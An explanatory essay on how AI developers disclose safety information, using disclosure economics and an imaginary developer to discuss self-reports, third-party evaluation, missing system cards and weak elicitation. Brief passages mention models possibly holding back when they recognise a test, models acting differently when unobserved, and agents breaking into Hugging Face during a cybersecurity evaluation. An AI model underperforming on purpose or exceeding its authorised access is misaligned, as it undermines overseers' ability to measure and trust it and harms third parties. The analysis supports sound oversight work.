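# Getting truthful safety disclosures from AI developers: self-reporting and third-party evaluation

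## What AI developers know and outsiders do not

In AI safety disclosure, a company that built an AI system tells outsiders, such as regulators, researchers and the public, about the system's abilities, faults and accidents. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies hold a great deal of private information, meaning facts that outsiders cannot observe without their help. Outsiders can learn these facts mainly by reading what the companies write about themselves or by having someone from outside examine the companies' models and conduct.

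Larkfield, an imaginary developer, plans to release a new model on 15 March. On 1 March its biology team finishes a test with the model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) switched off. The team gave 40 volunteers without specialist training a written planning task from a dangerous branch of biology. Of the 20 who had the model's help, 14 produced a plan that experts judged workable, compared with 4 of the 20 who had only a search engine. In a separate test with the safeguards on, the model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. Nobody outside Larkfield knows any of this.

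### Four kinds of private fact

The most obvious private fact is what the model can do, as shown by the result of 14 volunteers versus 4. Once Larkfield releases the model, outsiders can learn some of this by testing it themselves, though normally only with the safeguards on.

The company also knows how it trained and tested the model. Suppose the testing team had three days and used a February checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, rather than the version due for release. Suppose also that it put little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. The figure of 14 may then be too low, and a reader who sees the figure without the method can't tell.

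Larkfield also knows what has gone wrong. In January, a misconfigured test account gave outside customers access to the model without safeguards for six hours. No harm came of it. Near misses like this rarely reach any public record. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not near misses or anticipated risks.

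Last, the company knows what its managers decided and why. Larkfield's head of safety asked for a month's delay, and the chief executive refused because a rival was launching the same week. This information is in meeting notes and the memories of the people who were there, so no test of the model would reveal it.

Kolt and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, divide these facts slightly differently, into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. They place managers' decisions under mitigations, where they include cases in which a company's review procedures failed or the company never adopted them. They acknowledge that their categories overlap. The fourfold division also overlaps, since a skipped test is both a fact about testing and a decision, but it sorts facts by where an outsider would have to look: at the model, the test records, the incident logs, or the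 people in charge.

In 2024, major AI developers disclosed more about their models' risks than about the models' effects once in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for the measures taken against those risks, 32% for the sources of training data and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The scores are based on reports that the developers submitted, and they measure how much a company discloses rather than whether its disclosures are true. They are also two years old, so they are better evidence of which subjects companies disclosed least about than of how much any company discloses now.

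### Facts that nobody knows yet

A disclosure rule can reveal only what somebody at the company knows, however heavily it penalises concealment. Larkfield does not know whether any of the 14 volunteers could have carried out a plan in a real laboratory, or whether better elicitation would have raised the count to 18. It also does not know whether the model held back because it recognised that it was being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

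Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough, because developers can share only the information they have, and they do not fully understand the risks of a technology this new and this quickly adopted. The people who run the tests are often just as cautious. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, said it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

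Developers can be unaware of incidents too. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had by then reported it to law enforcement. A duty on OpenAI to report its incidents would probably have yielded nothing during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible.

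However, developers sometimes choose not to find something out. Larkfield, for example, could decide against spending another three weeks on elicitation. If the law requires the company to report results but not to look for them, it can avoid unwelcome results by running fewer tests. Preventing this requires a duty to test or testing by an outsider, since a stricter reporting rule would not help.

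### Truthful, complete and timely disclosure

A disclosure is truthful if every statement in it fits the developer's evidence. It is complete if it includes everything the developer knows that would change the recipient's judgement. It is timely if it arrives while the recipient can still act on it. A disclosure can easily have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose Larkfield publishes a report in June, three months after release, and its only sentence on biology gives the refusal rate of 98%. That sentence is truthful, but the report is badly incomplete because it omits the result without safeguards. That result matters as soon as somebody finds a way around the safeguards or steals the model, and nobody would guess it from the refusal rate. The report also comes too late for anyone who might have asked Larkfield to delay the release.

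Suppose instead that Larkfield writes to a regulator on 2 March that its model gives no meaningful help with dangerous biology. The letter is timely, with 13 days to spare, but it is false and omits the test. A report can also be complete without being truthful or timely, though this is more unusual. For example, Larkfield could publish every result, every incident and the full record of the managers' discussion in June, but add the false claim that outside experts had approved the release.

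Accuracy, completeness and timeliness each need a different check. An outsider with access to the model can test a statement about its abilities by repeating the experiment. To check completeness, the outsider has to find out what is missing, which usually means seeing the company's records or talking to its staff. To check timeliness, the outsider has to compare the date of the disclosure with the date the company found out, which is also private information.

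### Who carries out the assessment

A self-report is any safety statement that a developer writes about its own models, practices or incidents. The best-known form is the system card, or model card, which is published with a model and describes its tests, capabilities and risks. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is acceptable. If Larkfield's biology team runs the test and Larkfield's system card gives the result, the assessment is entirely first-party.

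Bommasani and colleagues distinguish this from second-party and third-party evaluation. A second-party evaluator is a contractor working for the developer. Larkfield might hire a firm of virologists to write harder questions and grade the answers. Larkfield would still choose what they look at, receive the results and decide what to say about them, however skilled and honest the virologists are. A third-party evaluator examines the model or the company's practices and reaches its own conclusions. For Larkfield, this might be an institute that designs its own test and puts its name to the findings, or an embedded evaluator who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

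Bommasani and colleagues credit third parties with three advantages. Thousands of people are willing to examine AI models, far more than any company could employ. They come from more varied backgrounds and so notice different faults. They are also independent, meaning free of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. The advantage of numbers applies mostly to models that are already public, since only a handful of people could test Larkfield's model before 15 March. Independence is a matter of degree, because an institute that needs Larkfield's permission to see an unreleased model has some reason to stay on good terms with Larkfield.

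The industry counts more kinds of work as third-party assessment. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gives outside assessment three functions. In confirmation, the outsider checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow. In robustness work, the outsider tests the same safety claim with its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider lends the developer expertise or labour. The Forum describes this third function as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised assessments or adding capacity, which is very close to what Bommasani and colleagues call second-party work. Readers therefore learn little from the word "external" in a system card unless they also know who chose the question and controlled the answer.

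The difference between confirmation and robustness matters in practice. An assessor who regrades the 40 plans could find that Larkfield miscounted, and one who reviews the method could object that three days were too few. Only one who runs a new and better test could find that the true figure is 18.

### Publication and confidential disclosure

A developer can publish a fact or give it in confidence to a regulator, and there are legitimate reasons to prefer confidence. The first is security, since an exact account of a flaw in the safeguards would help the next attacker, and a description of how Larkfield stores the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would help a thief. The second is misuse, since the test questions and the best of the 14 plans are dangerous in themselves. The third is trade secrets, since a rival could copy a training method that took Larkfield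 years to develop. These reasons do little to justify keeping the chief executive's refusal of a delay confidential.

In response to these objections, Bommasani and colleagues argue that a developer can describe risks in general terms without weakening security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks, while details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can repair it. They add that publishing what competitors already know does little harm, and that sensitive commercial facts can go to the government if it can keep them safe. They also believe the industry is so immature that companies could disclose considerably more with minimal harm to anything else of value. This is the boldest part of their case, and they present it as a strong belief rather than a measured result. Larkfield could publish the figures 14 and 4 without giving anyone instructions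 for causing harm, but it would also be showing people with bad intentions which model is worth stealing.

Kolt and colleagues propose that who receives information should depend on what it is about. Details of training would go only to governments. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. This is a demanding role for governments, which must be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it impartially. A regulator that learns of Larkfield's test on 2 March but has no biologists and no power to delay a release is barely better off than one that learns of it in June.

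Even when the regulator is capable, confidential disclosure prevents outsiders from checking the company or the official. Bommasani and colleagues would often put publication first, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens frequently identify a technology's harms, and governments have limited resources. In August 2026 the White House brought the leading AI companies together to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was not publishing the rules. Without the rules, outsiders cannot even tell what a company should have reported.

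### From voluntary commitments to the White House accord

Most early disclosure was voluntary. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), several companies promised to have internal and external experts attack their models to find faults, to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including dangerous-capability tests "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies had made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies could withhold details that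 would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, but they agreed to share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Binding duties followed in the European Union and in American states in 2025 and 2026. For the states, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

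Crowell & Moring describe four layers in the accord: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, the outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, which is a narrower task than finding out everything a model can do, and reports to the board committee. Larkfield could sign, hire an auditor, keep all its promises and still release its model on 15 March without telling anyone outside the company about the 14 volunteers. The accord would still give directors a source of information other than the managers who set the release date.

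An audit is a check against a stated standard, but the accord leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on schedule could therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

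## Voluntary disclosure and what silence reveals

Whether Larkfield gains by keeping quiet about its 14 volunteers depends on how outsiders interpret its silence. If customers and regulators assume the worst of any developer that publishes no test results, a mediocre result is better than none, and Larkfield will publish. Economists developed this argument around 1980 for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They call the process unraveling. Outsiders come to treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst companies disclose.

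### The unraveling argument

Suppose each developer has a safety quality between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every value is equally likely. Each developer knows its own figure and wants outsiders to think it is as high as possible. At first nobody discloses, and outsiders assume every developer is average, at 0.5. Developers above 0.5 are underrated, so they publish their figures. The silent developers now lie between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders lower their estimate of a silent developer to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then have a reason to publish, the estimate falls to 0.125, and the process repeats until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, applies the same reasoning to student grades between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the average among silent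 students is 2.9, and every silent student above 2.9 then wants to reveal theirs.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may hide any of them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them. Because he can always show the buyer his exact data, he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of the product's quality at least as high as the exact data would. The estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the estimate can never be too high either. The buyer ends up knowing everything that matters to the purchase. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledges.

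The result holds only under several conditions. The disclosure must be verifiable, so a company can withhold it but cannot fake it. Disclosing must cost nothing. Outsiders must know that the company has the evidence, and they must read silence sceptically. The company must also care what they think. Milgrom points out that he assumes an extreme form of verification, since his buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which no reader of a system card can do.

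Scepticism also works only if someone can use the information. Milgrom's game has another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour. Milgrom set this outcome aside because a real buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise information about a product. But a regulator with no biologists might come close to ignoring Larkfield's results because it could not interpret them.

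### Statements that nobody can check

Suppose Larkfield publishes no data and just states that its model is safe. The statement takes no effort to write, commits the company to nothing and gives third parties nothing to check. The most dangerous developer could write the same thing just as easily. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in 1982. If every developer wants to appear as safe as possible, outsiders learn nothing from either a developer's statement or its silence.

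Cheap talk can convey a little when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose Larkfield wants a regulator to overestimate its safety by only 0.1, because a larger error would lead to accidents that Larkfield would have to pay for. Two messages, "doubtful" and "sound", can then be believable. Developers below 0.3 choose "doubtful", and the regulator estimates their safety at 0.15, the middle of that range. Developers above 0.3 choose "sound", and the regulator estimates 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Everyone below 0.3 does better with "doubtful" and everyone above it with "sound", so the regulator can believe the message, but it learns only which group a company belongs to. If developers want an exaggeration of 0.25 or more, the regulator can no longer believe even these two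 messages.

Most of what developers publish is more credible than a bare assertion but falls short of proof. Outsiders can verify Larkfield's figure of 14 out of 20 if they are able to regrade the plans or repeat the test. Otherwise, readers have to trust the number, though a company that invents one risks being exposed by a later tester or its own staff. Smith notes that economic models of disclosure usually assume statements are truthful because an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit backs them. Outside evaluation of AI models therefore matters even when it finds nothing new, because it lets honest developers distinguish themselves from dishonest ones by proving their claims.

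### When disclosure is costly

Companies in financial markets do not disclose everything, and in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out Verrecchia's model, in which publishing information costs the company something, for instance because competitors can use it. A company's silence may then mean that the news is bad, or that it is good but not good enough to justify the cost.

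Suppose that publishing hurts a developer as much as a fall of 0.1 in outsiders' estimate of it on the 0-to-1 scale. A developer at the threshold t gets t − 0.1 if it publishes. If it stays silent, outsiders assume it lies somewhere between 0 and t and estimate it at t/2. The two are equal when t is 0.2, so one developer in five stays silent. The threshold is always twice the harm from publishing, so nobody publishes when that harm is 0.5.

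Disclosure would take up Larkfield's staff time, give hints to rivals and attract anyone looking for a model worth stealing. Verrecchia assumed that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news, an assumption that Smith says is commonly criticised. It looks especially doubtful for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the more dangerous the model, the more a thief can learn from the announcement. A developer's own rules can also make disclosure most costly for the results that outsiders most need. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky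 does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later finding by Verrecchia that more precise information instead lowers the threshold for disclosure, because a company hurts itself more by withholding it. By analogy, a developer with a large and careful trial has a stronger reason to publish the results than one with a three-day test of an old checkpoint.

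Costs can also explain late disclosure. Zhu suggests that they may fall over time, so that news not worth publishing in March becomes worth publishing in June. Larkfield's test result would reveal an unannounced product if published before 15 March, but very little of commercial value if published afterwards. Zhu also gives a less innocent explanation, that a manager with bad news may wait in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it. A report's date alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

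Developers as a group have little reason to want more disclosure. Publishing results raises outsiders' opinion of some developers and lowers their opinion of others, but leaves the average unchanged, so the group bears the costs and gains nothing. Smith concludes that a developer in this position would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. But it would be tempted to break that commitment whenever it had a good result.

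### Doubt about whether the evidence exists

Companies sometimes withhold information even when publishing it would cost them nothing. One of the explanations in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) fits AI developers closely: outsiders may not know whether the company has any evidence. A company that never ran a test cannot prove that it didn't, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. Milgrom had already suggested this extension, using the example of a salesman who has some number of data items that nobody can verify.

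Let p be the probability that a developer has evidence about its safety quality, and let t be the threshold below which it hides that evidence. The silent developers are of two kinds. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. A share pt have evidence and hide it, and their average is t/2. Outsiders cannot separate the two, so they credit every silent developer with the average of the whole group:

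((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt)

A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing by either choice, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Suppose there are 100 developers and p is 0.75, so 75 have evidence and 25 do not. The threshold t is then (√0.25 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. Of the 75 with evidence, 50 publish and 25 hide a result below one third. The 25 developers without evidence average one half and the 25 hiding a result average one sixth, so the silent developers together average one third, as the threshold requires. Because half of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, a sceptical outsider who guesses whether a particular one is doing so will be right only half the time.

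If p rises to 0.96, t falls to one sixth. Only four developers then have no evidence and 16 hide theirs, so four out of five silent developers are hiding evidence.

| Chance that a developer has evidence (p) | It hides results below (t) | Share of all developers hiding evidence | Share of all developers that are silent | Chance that a silent developer is hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% | 71% | 29% |
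| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

A duty to test raises p, so outsiders can infer more from silence even if the law doesn't require anyone to publish. As p rises from 0.75 to 0.96, outsiders halve their estimate of a silent developer's quality, and 30 more developers in every 100 publish. But when p rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the share of developers hiding evidence rises from 21% to 25%, because more of them have something bad to hide and the claim to have no evidence is still fairly believable. Concealment in this example peaks at p = 0.75. A testing duty that many developers ignore could therefore increase the number of hidden results, although outsiders would still learn more overall.

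The duty works only if outsiders believe that companies obey it. Readers could draw conclusions from Larkfield's silence in April if it had announced in January that its biology test would end on 1 March, but not if it had tested in secret. Dye's calculation also treats having evidence as a matter of chance, whereas a real developer can choose not to test.

Smith adds that the algebra is the same if the developers assumed to have no evidence do have it, but their managers do not care what outsiders think. A developer that publishes nothing out of indifference therefore makes every other developer's silence look less suspicious.

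### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Everything so far depends on outsiders drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a simple laboratory game. A sender decided whether to share private information with a receiver, who then acted on whatever information was available. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do and recorded receivers' own beliefs.

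Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling stopped early. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback, so senders had good reason to withhold it.

A small amount of trust is enough to let developers hide bad results. In the earlier case where all developers have evidence, suppose that a quarter of the audience always credits a silent company with 0.5, while the rest work out the true average for silent companies. A developer at the threshold t gets 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × t/2 by staying silent, which equals t when t is 0.2, so one developer in five hides its result. If half the audience is that trusting, one in three does.

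A laboratory game may understate how sceptical readers of AI disclosures are, because it leaves out the journalists and researchers whose work involves distrusting companies. But a lack of feedback may make real readers less sceptical. A receiver who repeatedly found out what silent senders had been hiding could learn to suspect them, whereas people who read AI companies' reports seldom find out what an unpublished system card would have contained.

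Sceptical readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption protects the buyer if he knows how many items there were. If Larkfield ran 30 tests and its system card describes ten, only a reader who knows about the 30 will wonder about the other 20.

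### Missing and late documents from AI developers

The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 promised a report on each significant new model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 opinion piece, describes two departures from that practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Some people defend the companies by arguing that the commitments do not specifically require a report to come out alongside the model. The promise also covers only "significant" releases, and a company can decide that a particular model does not qualify.

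For those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, which is the doubt Dye described. Google might have had bad results, no results, or a report delayed by the launch schedule. The eventual report removed the doubt, but too late for anyone who had already started using the model. The missing card for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret. A company might skip the card for a model it regards as a minor update with little new risk, but without a card, readers cannot check that judgement. Neither case is good evidence that a company was hiding a dangerous finding.

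It was clearer that evidence existed when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, reports that the group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked a follow-up question, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model.

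That inference rests on timing and contradicts Google's first answer. The second answer matters more for the theory, because once Google said it had done further evaluations, nobody could attribute its silence about the results to a lack of evidence. Nor could anyone check its assurance that the results were favourable until it published them. If Gallagher is right about the model, the silence also has a possible innocent explanation, since a full model card on 12 February would have announced Gemini 3.1 Pro a week early. That is a disclosure cost of the kind Verrecchia describes, and it would have disappeared on launch day.

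xAI was late with a policy. According to Gallagher, its first draft of a safety framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August, six months after the company's self-imposed deadline under the Seoul commitments. Silence about a policy is easier to read than silence about a test, since the likeliest reason for not publishing a framework is not having finished one. The deadline helped too, because anyone could see that the company had missed it.

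What happened next shows how little disclosure may achieve by itself. The August framework barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. Outsiders had both the rule and the score, but that did not keep the model off the market. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own.

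Indices that compare developers can make gaps in disclosure easier to notice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside safety testing by late 2025. OpenAI listed nine outside groups and Anthropic two. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named a research academy under China's industry ministry. Google and xAI reported outside testing but did not name the testers. The entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

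xAI did not name its evaluators, so readers cannot ask them whether they did the work. Its answer to the institute's survey is therefore close to a claim that any company could make, whether or not it was true. The three blank entries are ambiguous in the way Dye described. They could mean that there was no outside testing or that the company kept the testing to itself. Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index have the same limitation, since a company that had never measured the effects of its models in use would score as badly as one that had measured them and hidden the results. An index helps readers who have limited attention, but it would have to record which tests each company had run to remove the doubt about whether evidence exists.

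### Whether silence costs developers anything

Unraveling happens only if silence hurts the company, and the case that it does is weak. Researchers and journalists noticed each of these gaps, but they are not major customers of Google or OpenAI. Businesses choosing a model care about performance and price, and most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers. Neither Transformer nor Gallagher reports that a customer left, an investor withdrew or a regulator imposed a fine over the missing and late documents. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation in early 2026 at $730 billion. Because a valuation depends on much besides system cards, this one could include a small penalty for silence, but it is hard to reconcile with a large one.

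Investors may even push in the opposite direction. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. This was a prediction about commitments in general, not evidence of how investors react to a late system card. Regulators could not fine developers for breaching the voluntary White House commitments. California has since made some disclosure compulsory, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, or about 0.00014% of that valuation.

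Companies in other industries do publish bad news. Smith reports that managers release unfavourable earnings forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, since those models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. He suggests that managers want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for disclosing late. A developer that releases several AI models a year could build a similar reputation, but only if its audience eventually finds out what the developer knew at each release.

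## Reports that are accurate but misleading

A developer can publish on time and write only true sentences, yet still leave readers with a false belief. Suppose Larkfield makes four true statements about biology in its system card. It reports that it has no evidence that its model can guide a novice through laboratory work, but it never ran a laboratory test. It reports that the model completed 30% of a set of planning tasks, but it allowed the model only one attempt at each. It reports that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests, but it leaves out the model's results without safeguards. Finally, it reports that it considers the risk acceptable, but it does not explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

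### Avoiding the test

Larkfield has no evidence about laboratory work because it did not look for any. Economists call this strategic ignorance, which means staying uninformed on purpose because the knowledge would be a disadvantage. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies it in companies that check their own compliance with pollution rules. Commentators thought that companies ran too few of these checks for fear that the findings would be used against them. In the paper's analysis, the law has to give a company a reason to look for violations as well as a reason to correct them.

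Suppose a further test would cost Larkfield $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of revealing a dangerous flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $20 million, and leaving it unfixed would carry a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm. On average, testing and fixing would cost $6 million ($1 million plus a quarter of $20 million) and prevent $12.5 million of harm, so the test is worth running for society as a whole. But suppose a court would make Larkfield pay the full $100 million if it had known about the flaw, and only $10 million if it had not. Larkfield then does better not to run the test, because it expects to pay $1.25 million without it (one eighth of $10 million) and $6 million with it, since it would fix any flaw it found.

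Charging the company for the full harm, whether or not it knew about the flaw, would solve this, since skipping the test would then cost $12.5 million on average. But that works only if the company can pay, which is doubtful for the worst harms AI developers discuss. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the company investigated. If Larkfield owed $60 million for harm from a flaw it had never looked for, skipping the test would cost $7.5 million on average, so it would run the test. However, a regulator would have to judge the company's effort, which is much harder than counting its tests.

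*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts how some American states tried to make it safer for companies to look for their own environmental problems. They created a privilege under which confidential documents from regular environmental self-audits could not be used in court. This privilege gives companies one less reason to avoid looking, but it also keeps the findings from people who might have been harmed. In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued its own policy to encourage companies to find, disclose and correct violations.

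Forcing companies to disclose what they find has a more complicated effect, because it also changes how much they investigate. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared voluntary and mandatory disclosure when someone can investigate an asset before selling it. He found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, since a seller who can publish good news and withhold bad news has little to lose by looking. He concluded that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers because it stops them from withholding bad news. His model concerns the value of the asset and gives liability no special role, which is why his sellers investigate too much, whereas Pfaff and Sanchirico's polluters investigate too little.

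A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that mandatory disclosure does not give the best outcome if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers are usually in that position. Larkfield's biologists have worked with earlier checkpoints and can guess how a laboratory test would turn out. If a rule only requires them to publish results, they can skip the tests most likely to go badly.

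A duty to test prevents strategic ignorance if it specifies what the developer must test, how hard it must try and by what date, and if an outsider can check whether it complied. If the duty lets the developer choose the method, a developer that would have skipped testing can run a weak test instead.

### Testing with weak elicitation

Larkfield's model completed 30% of the planning tasks when it had one attempt at each. If its chance of success is 30% on every attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). Larkfield could truthfully publish either figure, but a reader would probably conclude that the model is weak after seeing 30% and dangerous after seeing 97%.

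The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the model instead always succeeds on three tasks in ten and always fails on the other seven, its success rate over ten attempts is still 30%. The single-attempt average is the same in both cases, so a useful report needs both the single-attempt and ten-attempt rates. Which rate matters more depends on the misuse. A hacker can run ten attacks and see which one succeeds, whereas a novice with ten biological protocols may have no easy way to tell which one works.

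The number of attempts a model is allowed has made a large difference to its score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, gives the example of Google DeepMind, which reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. The score was about 0.72 when recalculated to allow several attempts. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. It later gave models a single attempt on AI research tasks, as OpenAI did.

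Poor tools and settings can also lower a score. Anthropic measured its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier measured 0.51, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. On one set of cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. AI Lab Watch does not think the model was dangerous, only that Meta's tests could not have ruled it out. It also calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little about their elicitation for systematic analysis. The examples therefore show that large errors happen, but not how often.

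The format of a test can also hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes OpenAI's use of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and its o3 and older o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was hardly concealment, but a reader who saw only the two equal scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

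More attempts and better tools do not help if the model recognises the test and holds back.

### Results with and without safeguards

The 98% refusal rate in Larkfield's card describes the model with its safeguards on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI call this kind of result post-mitigation in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). A pre-mitigation result comes from a version that refuses nothing, like the one Larkfield's volunteers used. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both, because the right decision depends on the two results together.

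| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | Perhaps safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Perhaps safe on the company's own servers, with the model's weights well protected | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

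Larkfield's card gives the refusal rate, so a reader knows that the model belongs in the left-hand column but not which row it belongs in. If Larkfield had instead published only the results from the 14 volunteers, the reader would know the row but not the column.

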